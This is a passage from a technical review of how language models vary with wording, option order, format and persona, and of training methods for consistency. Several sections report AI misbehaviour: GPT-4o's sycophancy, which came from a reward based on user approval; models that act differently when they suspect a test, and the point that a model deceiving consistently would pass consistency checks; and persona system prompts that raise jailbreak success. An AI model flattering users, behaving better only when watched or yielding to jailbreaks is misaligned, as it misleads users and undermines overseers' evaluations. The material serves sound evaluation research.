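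They also prove a lower limit on the error of any invariant classifier. Such a classifier gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, so its best choice is the answer that is correct most often there. It is still wrong on the rest of the orbit, and the limit is the sum of these errors over all orbits. Some invariant classifier reaches this limit if the available models are flexible enough.

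Suppose the gas question has 100 equally common wordings, and the correct answer is nitrogen for 97 of them and oxygen for the other three. The best invariant model answers nitrogen every time and is right 97% of the time. That is better than a model that was right on 90% of the wordings, but worse than one that was right on 99%. Invariance improves accuracy only if it removes more errors than it forces. The lowest error rate an invariant model can reach depends on how often people use each wording. If the three exceptions account for a fifth of what users ask, it rises from 3% to 20%. If chained rewordings merge two equally common questions with different answers into one orbit, it rises to 50%.

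Augmenting the data with all 100 wordings and the target "nitrogen" trains the model to make the three errors, and adding more copies only makes it more confident in them. An invariant model with well-calibrated confidence would give nitrogen a probability of 0.97. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends bounds of this kind from accuracy to calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

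### Excessive invariance

Training against irrelevant changes can also teach a model to ignore relevant ones. Suppose a model has learned to disregard sentences added to the gas question, and a user adds "The room I mean is full of argon." If the model still answers nitrogen, it is too invariant. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines a change as semantic if it alters the correct answer, as judged by an oracle such as a person, and as a nuisance if it doesn't. A model can fail by reacting to nuisances or by ignoring semantic changes.

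Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the second failure with an image classifier whose computation can run backwards. They combined the class scores from one picture with the rest of the internal information from another, then ran the computation backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A different attack exposed the same weakness in an ordinary network. They attribute the weakness partly to the log loss, which rewards a model for finding enough features to predict the label but not for using the others.

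Training for robustness can make this worse, as Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test pictures, it would keep giving the correct original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures within this limit to look like other digits, and asked 40 people to label them.

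| | Pictures that people gave a new label | Classifier's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pictures altered by a program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 pictures altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier gave 96% of the program's pictures their original label, so it was as stable as guaranteed. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that turn one digit into another. Other defended networks had the same problem. On the program's successful alterations at this limit, five defended networks agreed with people between 8% and 27% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Some of the defences were not designed for changes of this size.

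Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of similarity, which would solve the problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It would place every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different label, so anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. By the same argument, a rule that always identified which prompts deserve the same answer would already provide most of what is needed to answer them.

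Networks trained on pixel changes agreed with people somewhat more often when they were also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which are changes that really are irrelevant. But those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### When augmentation is suboptimal despite a correct symmetry

Augmentation can be a poor choice even if every transformation preserves the correct answer. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on yes-or-no questions. They assume that transformations preserve the correct answer, but they don't assume that transformed examples are as common as the originals.

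In the easiest case, one of the rules available to the learner fits both the original and the transformed examples. Augmentation then reduces the number of examples needed, but it isn't optimal because it applies the symmetry only to the training examples. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and their negatives, and changing the sign of an input that occurs in the data never changes its correct answer. Each available rule labels exactly two of the positive numbers "yes" and everything else "no". Every rule labels −3 "no", so if 3 occurs, its correct answer must also be "no". The same reasoning gives the answer for every other number without any training. But augmentation has to pick one of the rules, which will wrongly label two numbers "yes", and those numbers may appear in the test. The optimal method avoids this by considering the whole orbit of each test example, meaning the example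 and all its transformed versions.

Augmentation can do harm when no available rule fits the transformed examples. For example, if land birds always appear on land and water birds always appear on water in a set of photographs, a learner that can judge only by the background can find the right rule from one labelled photograph. Augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background and the same label. Now "water means water bird" and "water means land bird" are each right on exactly half of the photographs, so the learner can't choose between them. Shao and colleagues show that the best methods in this setting keep track of which examples are original, which ordinary augmentation does not do. A large language model can use many more features than the background, so it should run into this problem less often. Shao and colleagues leave open what augmentation guarantees for transformations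 that don't form a group, which would include cues and most rewordings.

### Which response should be the reference

Cues don't form a group because they lack inverses, but this is useful for consistency training. It sets the clean prompt apart from all its wrapped versions, so the response to the clean prompt is a natural reference for the others to match. If the cue is irrelevant, nothing is lost by answering as though it weren't there. But the clean answer is the wrong target when the added text matters, as with the room full of argon, or when earlier training has made the clean answers themselves faulty.

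An orbit of reordered questions has no clean member. Chen and colleagues regard every transformed version of a dataset as equally informative, and the estimate from each as equally valid. The trainer must therefore combine the responses, usually by taking the majority or the mean. The mean can overrule a correct majority, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The majority can also be wrong, and the mean doesn't always correct it. Suppose only two options are plausible, and consider the probability that a model gives to the correct one in four placements:

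| Probability of the correct option | Majority choice | Mean probability | Choice by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | Wrong | 0.575 | Right |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 | Wrong | 0.475 | Wrong |

Training a model on its majority answer across versions of a prompt reinforces that answer whether it is right or wrong. When the versions represent two political sides, there may be no majority, and there is no obvious way to average two essays. A trainer could instead write a neutral prompt and use the model's response to it as the target, or train the model to match a rate across the two sides, such as how often it refuses requests.

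The choice of reference input also determines which faults a trainer can see. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same mistake can count as too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on that choice. Suppose the model answers "nitrogen" to the longer question about the room full of argon. If the reference is the plain gas question, the modelLED has failed to change its answer when it should have. If the reference is "What is the main gas in a room full of argon?", which the model answers correctly, it has changed its answer because of wording that doesn't matter. A trainer who compares the longer question only with the plain one will see matching answers and miss the mistake.

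### Specifying relations instead of single responses

Pres and colleagues argue that trainers should specify both what each response should be and how responses should relate to each other. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, which can miss sycophancy. For example, a model's praise for a poem may look reasonable until it criticises the same poem because the user said they disliked it. Pres and colleagues accept that training on single responses might produce consistency if the data covered enough cases. But they think easily obtained text has nearly run out, and these faults are still common.

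Their proposal uses a relation R between prompts and a relation S between responses. A pair scores −1 if R holds and S doesn't, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, R could be "these prompts ask the same question but state different opinions" and S could be "these responses mean the same". Scoring doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and R doesn't have to come from a group. However, if S is equality, the problem with chains returns. A model that is consistent on each neighbouring pair in the chain of gas questions must give the first and last questions the same answer, even if no one compares them directly.

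One objection is that this only moves the difficulty from writing good responses to writing good relations. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses agree is much easier than producing a consistent response, and that language models can do the judging at scale. This is a good reply for S but a weaker one for R, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that deciding which prompts deserve the same answer is as hard as the task itself. The reply works best for cues, where the trainer creates the pair and knows what was added. One of Pres and colleagues' own examples shows how easily a relation can go wrong. They require contradictory statements to receive contradictory verdicts, which works if one of the statements is true. But "oxygen makes up most of the air" and "argon makes up most of the air" contradict each other and are both false, so the rule as written would penalise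 a model for judging both correctly.

Another objection is that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it says almost nothing. Pres and colleagues again suggest adding a second training signal, such as a reward for helpful and specific responses. If that signal is a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, it also tends to preserve any errors that model made consistently.

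They treat rigidity as an open empirical question. Consistency could reduce performance on tasks where a model should respond to context, but they suggest that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile in high-stakes settings if the model becomes more predictable and easier to audit. Because of the lower limit on the error of invariant classifiers, this loss is at least the share of prompts whose correct answer differs from the one their group receives. A trainer can reduce the loss by defining narrower relations, but this requires more of the judgement that the first objection was about.

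Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. On balance, they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent across many more comparisons. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, since a model that deceives the same way every time would pass all of those comparisons.

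## How much released models vary with wording, order, framing and persona

Rewording questions usually changes a model's average accuracy very little, but it changes many of the individual answers. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. A test of sensitivity to wording therefore also has to measure how often a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same.

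### Separating sensitivity from sampling noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how rewording an instruction affects the consistency of 25 models acting as judges, which grade existing text. The 880 items covered four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. Each judge assessed each item four times, twice under each of two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is the difference between how often a judge gave the same answer across the two instructions and how often it did so when an instruction was repeated.

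Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities of verdict k under the two instructions. Two verdicts agree with probability Σpₖqₖ across the instructions, and with an average probability of ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) when the instruction stays the same. Subtracting the second from the first gives

−½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

If a judge answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one instruction and 0.6 under a reworded one, its answers agree with probability 0.58 across the two instructions and 0.67, on average, when the same instruction is repeated. Rewording therefore lowers agreement by 0.09. If the probabilities don't change with the wording, the expected drop is zero, however random the judge is.

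The coherence ratings show why the repeats matter:

| Judge | Agreement after rewording | Agreement on repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.720 | 0.742 | −0.022 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in an agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its rating for 28% of summaries when the instruction was reworded, but it also changed 26% when the instruction was identical, so the 28% figure is little evidence of high sensitivity to wording. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, so that setting doesn't guarantee repeatable answers.

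Noise can also hide sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent by both measures inside an agent harness (software that runs a model through a longer task), yet the estimated effect of rewording fell. Under the formula, if added randomness halves every gap between pₖ and qₖ, the measured effect falls to a quarter. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. By that rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro's small difference isn't evidence that it is stable.

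Among the remaining results, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for factuality, 0.045 for preference and 0.034 for relevance. Much of the coherence drop comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. The drop shrank to 0.074 when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low". After they accounted for similarity between models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest drop they considered meaningful. The judges included no OpenAI model.

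Repeats rule out only one alternative explanation. A rewording can also change the meaning slightly, make the task harder, or lead to a correct response that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* call for the same judgement.

### Wording

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased factual questions and maths problems. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across wordings. These averages hid nearly all of the variation, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The most common result differed from the original one for 13.9% of questions, and the model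 gave more than one kind of result for 29.7%. On grade-school maths problems, the two figures were 3.1% and 15.1%. The highest across all models and datasets were about 23% and 47%, both from small models.

Part of this variation may have other causes. A few of the paraphrases may have changed the question, since people who checked about 1,250 of them agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that they asked exactly the same thing. Faghih and colleagues also relied on deterministic settings to remove noise, which the *JudgeSense* results suggest doesn't always work. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

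Much stronger models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four similar versions, and each model attempted every prompt six times. The researchers used these attempts to estimate how often a model would succeed once, four times in a row on one prompt, and four times in a row on all four versions.

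| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | Four attempts at each of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. This figure is useful to anyone who needs a model to be right every time, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because four unrelated prompts would produce nearly the same drop. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four versions were independent, it would succeed on all four 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), compared with the actual 80.5%. The original prompts and their variants were also about equally difficult. The result does show that success on one version is a poor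 guide to success on the next, which would be surprising if a model either had a skill or lacked it.

About half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Some versions were harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. The scores probably understate reliability on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. More than half of the prompts included a picture, and visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score in the last column from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

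Some failures were due to excessive invariance. Edits within a family can change the correct answer, and in 8% of wrong answers the model missed the changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Format

The largest reported effects come from formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that changing only the prompt's format could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points when the prompt included a few worked examples. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which compared 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, attributes much of the variation between prompts to scoring methods that miss correct answers when they are phrased unexpectedly. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers,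 although such judges are also sensitive to wording.

However, some format failures are real, and they matter when another program has to read the output. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured data format. They used an original prompt and three rewordings, and ran each three times. The first four numeric columns show how often the output contained valid JSON, and the last shows how often a reworded prompt led to the same category as the original.

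| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 91–93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% | 94–95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% | 83–94% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38% | 29% | 89% | 14% | 20–35% |

Qwen2.5 kept choosing the same categories under two of the rewordings but often produced invalid JSON. Random variation can't explain this, because with the original prompt the model produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98% of items. Olmo 3's low agreement on categories is much weaker evidence of an effect of wording, because even with the original prompt it chose the same category in all three runs for only 34% of items.

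Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar problem in five compact models from 2025. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries. When the original task called for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label. The other 78% were outside the allowed answers, often because the model had switched to conversational prose. A program that looks for an exact label would mark such a response wrong even if it gave the right answer in prose.

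### Order

A model that prefers one answer position can get a question right by accident. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answering a multiple-choice question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. In the original order, "heat" was at A and the model chose it, so a benchmark that used only that order would have marked it correct. But the model also chose A in the three other cyclic orders, where A was "electrical", "solar" and then "light". In those orders it gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and gave the rest to the option at A.

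Larger models are much steadier when answer choices are reordered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the choices in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the paper interprets as randomness. Balanced gains and losses don't establish this, because a bias towards one letter could also produce them. Shuffling moves the correct answer onto that letter about as often as it moves it away. However, the models also chose the letters about equally often, which is evidence against such a bias.

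High accuracy can hide an effect of answer order. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test in which Tamba gave four commercial models every possible order of the answers. The test could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that reordering the answers could change little. A strong model that is stable on an easy test may therefore still be affected by order on a hard one.

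Bellibatlu and colleagues showed judge models every pair of passages or responses in both orders, so the correct choice came first half the time. The median judge chose the first candidate 51.8% of the time for relevance and 50.4% for preference, and no judge exceeded 60%, so these judges had no strong overall preference for the first position. Some verdicts could still have depended on the order if about as many shifted towards the first candidate as towards the second.

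### Persona

A persona, like the political side a user takes, should not change whether a model helps with a serious crime. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven older open models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used three established methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests, then sent the same jailbreaks to each model under five system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). Each system prompt described a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable, and none mentioned safety.

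With one jailbreak method, the conscientious persona raised the number of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 2 7B from one (2%) by default to 29 (58%). With another method, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% by default to 2% under one of the personas. The conscientious persona raised Llama 2 7B's rate by only four points with one of the other two methods and not at all with the other, so no persona was safe or unsafe in general. Without a jailbreak, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any persona.

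Park and colleagues also report that at least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method. Chance alone could explain this count. If the six rates in each combination differed only by chance, the default would be the highest in about one combination in six, and some persona would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21. The evidence that personas matter comes instead from the size of the largest shifts.

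To separate the effect of persona from that of wording, the researchers reworded each description ten times and measured jailbreak success against Llama 2 13B. Personality accounted for about 74% of the variance in success rates, and the five personalities kept the same ranking. Wording also had an effect, since the original agreeable persona had a success rate of 6% while its rewordings averaged 18.4%. Ordinary role prompts shared by users changed the rate too. Compared with the default, their effects ranged from a ten-point drop with a performance engineer prompt to a 50-point rise with a philosophy tutor prompt.

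### Users' opinions and approval

Framing can affect a model's reasoning as well as its answer. GPT-3.5, for example, argued for wrong answers that the prompt had hinted at. Released models have also been sycophantic without such hints. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

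OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because users may approve of a model that tells them what they want to hear.

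OpenAI later added such a measurement. Its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real use. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so training targeted something close to what the test measures. The score rates single responses, so it doesn't directly measure whether an answer changes with the user's opinion.

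### Signs of being tested

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, which would affect any measurement of its safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the suspicion had improved the model's behaviour in some tests, though the suppression may have had other effects.

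Signs that a scenario is a test, like misleading hints, should not change how safely a model acts. They are harder to remove than a hint the trainer has added as a single sentence, because they are often spread through the whole scenario, in an invented company, an unusually tidy set of emails or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. Replacing these details also changes the task, so if the model then acts differently, the tester can't tell whether removing the signs or changing the task caused it. Adding "this is not a test" doesn't solve the problem, because real users rarely write that and the sentence may itself suggest a test.

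Replaying real conversations avoids the invented details, but few of them contain the high-stakes choices that safety tests examine. A trainer can more easily start with an ordinary request and add "this is a test", which produces a proper pair of clean and wrapped prompts. However, a model that learns to ignore this explicit statement may still react when the details of a scenario suggest a test.

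## Experiments on order: learned and built-in invariance compared

Reordering is one of the few changes to a prompt for which a developer can either train a model to be invariant or guarantee invariance by design. Because the reorderings form an exact group, experiments can measure how close training comes to guaranteed invariance, how much accuracy each approach loses, and how much computation it uses.

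### The cost of covering an orbit

Averaging over every order at run time is practical for four options, which have 24 orders, but n options have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, which is more than three million for ten options. Averaging over cyclic shifts takes much less computation because there are only n of them. A cyclic shift moves every option along by the same number of places, and options that pass the end return to the front.

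| Options | All orders | Cyclic shifts | Separate sets of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 362,880 |

The shifts balance out a simple preference for one position, but they hardly change which options are next to each other. If the gas question lists oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon, nitrogen comes directly after oxygen in three of the four shifts, and oxygen never comes directly after nitrogen. Swapping those two options gives an order from a different set of shifts, where a vote may have a different winner. A vote over the shifts therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer for every order, as Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM*.

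The order of implausible options affects models' answers in practice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a test on 20-option questions in which only a few options were plausible. Shuffling only the implausible options, while keeping each plausible option's position and letter fixed, changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% and 11.0%. A method that balances only the positions of the plausible options would miss much of this effect.

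Even so, averaging over a few balanced orders can help. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied language models that grade text by choosing a score from a list. Each judge graded every item ten times, using ten balanced orders of the list built from cyclic shifts, ten random orders, or the same order throughout. Average scores from the balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than those from the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. The improvement came from the judges with the strongest position bias, and balancing made little difference for the others.

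### Position codes and attention masks

An architecture can avoid these drawbacks by never receiving the order. A transformer gets information about order from position codes, which depend on each token's place in the prompt, and from an attention mask, which determines which other tokens each token can draw on. In an ordinary language model, these are only the earlier tokens. Removing the position codes isn't enough, because a network can reconstruct the order from this mask alone, as Kazemnejad and colleagues proved.

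In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) apply set-based prompting to a trained model without adjusting its weights. The method gives the options shared position codes and blocks attention between them, as in *Narrow Decision Models*. The first token of every option gets the same code, and the count continues from there within each option. Tokens after the options can still attend to all of them, and the position codes of these later tokens don't depend on the options' order.

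The proof relies on the fact that the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. At each layer, attention computes a token's new representation as a weighted sum of information from the tokens it can draw on. Suppose the gas question occupies positions 1 to 10. The first token of "nitrogen" has position 11 wherever the option appears in the list, and it draws on the same question. Reordering the options therefore moves its representation without changing it, so the next layer receives the same information. This holds at every layer, so the token that produces the answer sums over the same representations in any order.

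Blocking attention between options also preserves their meaning. Egressy and Stühmer give the example of two facts, that someone finds Paris great and that they find London awful. If the facts share position codes but all their tokens can attend to each other, swapping "great" and "awful" leaves the model with the same words and position codes, so it can't tell which city the person prefers.

The guarantee holds only if the options aren't labelled with letters or numbers, because labels reveal the order. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put numbered labels back, accuracy improved in every order but the guarantee no longer applied. Computers also round as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies in their tests with 32-bit numbers. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*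 (2026) reports that fixing the order of addition prevents these differences with 16-bit numbers.

### Accuracy gained and lost

Set-based prompting makes some models less accurate. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and compared each model's accuracy with what the unmodified model scored under each of the 24 possible option orders. For the Llama 2 models, accuracy with set-based prompting was within or above the middle half of the 24 scores. For Llama 3, it was as low as the unmodified model's accuracy under the worst order. They suggest three reasons for such losses: the model does less computation, it can't compare the options while reading them, and the altered position codes are unlike anything in its training.

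Fine-tuning can address the last of these. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained a model on prompts in the set-based format. They report significantly better accuracy on MMLU and on two tests they hadn't used for training.

Egressy and Stühmer provide the most detailed comparison. Their architecture, Set-LLM, uses shared position codes, blocks attention between options, and lets prompt tokens draw on both earlier and later text. They fine-tuned five models in both ordinary and Set-LLM form on four multiple-choice datasets. The table gives the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options. The third column counts a question only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

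| Model | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, right in every order | Vote over all orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Set-LLM removed the large losses in the third column and lowered average accuracy by at most a tenth of a point. Across all four datasets, it beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases and the vote in 16. On ARC-Challenge, however, the vote was more accurate for the three largest models, though it needed up to 24 runs per question and Set-LLM needed one.

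Much of Set-LLM's extra accuracy came from two-way reading rather than from invariance. Egressy and Stühmer also tested a version of Gemma 2B that could draw on later text but kept ordinary position codes, so it was still sensitive to order. It averaged 61.3% on ARC-Challenge, which accounts for about five of the nearly nine points that Set-LLM added, but it answered only 34.5% of the questions correctly in every order. The consistency therefore came from the shared position codes and blocked attention. Egressy and Stühmer don't say whether they shuffled the options when fine-tuning the ordinary models, so it's unclear from their results how much of the gap augmentation would have closed.

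### Training on shuffled options

More recent experiments did shuffle the options. *Prism-1* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on 9,100 multiple-choice decisions, with a new random order each time. After three passes through the data, a single shuffle still changed 5.6% of one model's answers and 6.0% of the other's. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The researchers also separated the effect of an option's letter from that of its place in the list. Exchanging the letters while the options stayed in place changed 14.0% of Qwen's answers before training and 3.8% afterwards. For Gemma, the figure fell from 9.1% to 5.4%. Moving the options while each kept its letter still changed 8.4% of Qwen's answers and 6.8% of Gemma's after training, more than an ordinary shuffle did, possibly because it put the letters out of sequence, which the models hadn't seen in training.

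Sorting the options alphabetically also gives exact invariance, since every order then leads to the same prompt. But a model that scores perfectly on a test of reordering for this reason can still choose partly by position. In the gas question, nitrogen would always come third, so a model biased against third place would always be less likely to choose it. Adding an option such as ammonia would move nitrogen to fourth. In the *Prism-1* experiment, adding one irrelevant option moved 3.1% and 2.2% of the two models' answers from one original option to another when the list was sorted, and 3.3% and 2.7% when it wasn't.

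Training on shuffled options can sometimes replace voting over several orders. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a small model built to choose between options, whose answers depended on option order for about 26% of questions. Fine-tuning on shuffled options reduced this about as much as voting over an average of 4.1 orders per question, and required no extra computation when the model was used. Adapting the model to read the options in parallel was much more effective, leaving 0.5% of answers dependent on order.

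### Training against the worst order

Shuffled training minimises the average loss over orders, which can hide one very bad order. If a prompt has six possible orders, losses of 0.1 in five of them and 1.9 in the sixth have the same average as a loss of 0.4 in all six. An alternative is to minimise the largest loss:

minimise E[max over g of L(gx)],

where L(gx) is the model's loss on the prompt x in order g. This objective prefers the model with a loss of 0.4 in every order.

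*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to worked examples placed in a prompt before the question. Ten examples have as many orders as ten options, too many to try during training, so a second, smaller network learns to propose difficult ones. It estimates how much harder the task would become if any two examples were swapped, turns these estimates into probabilities for different orders, and draws one. Training alternates between adjusting this network to raise the language model's loss and adjusting the language model to lower it. The developer discards the smaller network afterwards, so running the finished model takes no more computation than before.

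They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,950 prompts from 13 tasks, then tested it on 100 prompts from each of four other tasks. The score measures how closely the output matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the average over orders, followed by the score when every prompt is in its worst order.

| Worked examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random shuffling | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
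| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

PEARL had the best average and the best worst case each time, while random shuffling made little difference. But the model was only slightly less sensitive to order with PEARL than with shuffling. With three examples, the gap between the average and the worst order was 16.2 points for PEARL and 16.4 for shuffling, and with four it was 23.5 and 25.9. Most of PEARL's advantage in the worst order came from doing better in every order. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that difficult orders teach an advanced model more than random ones do.

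The worst scores fall as examples are added, partly because there are more orders to choose from. Two examples can be arranged in two orders and four in 24, so the lowest score would drop even if order caused only random variation.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence for training on the worst order. A network learned to predict the output of a linear function from a few input-output pairs. In the standard version, the pairs are independent random draws, so every order is equally likely and shuffling would add nothing. With three pairs, ordinary training still left an average error of 1.45 and a worst-order error of 2.67. PEARL reduced these to 0.86 and 0.92, making the network nearly invariant to order. With five pairs, it reduced the worst-order error from 5.03 to 1.33.

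Averaging over every order at run time would remove the gap, but it would take 24 runs for four worked examples, and written answers are hard to average. PEARL avoids both problems. Trained on prompts with five examples, it improved the worst-order score by 24% to 40% on prompts with 8 to 64 examples. It is a reasonable choice when a model has to write text and can't run many times, but not when the answer must be the same in every order.

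### Data and computation

Experiments outside language can isolate the effect of symmetry more cleanly. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted them at a third. Rotating, moving or reflecting the whole scene should change the prediction in the same way. They compared a transformer with this equivariance built in to one without it. Neither model depended on the order of its input tokens, so the comparison concerns only spatial symmetries.

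With enough data that the networks never had to see an example twice, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the ordinary one at every training budget. The curves that Brehmer and colleagues fitted to their results were

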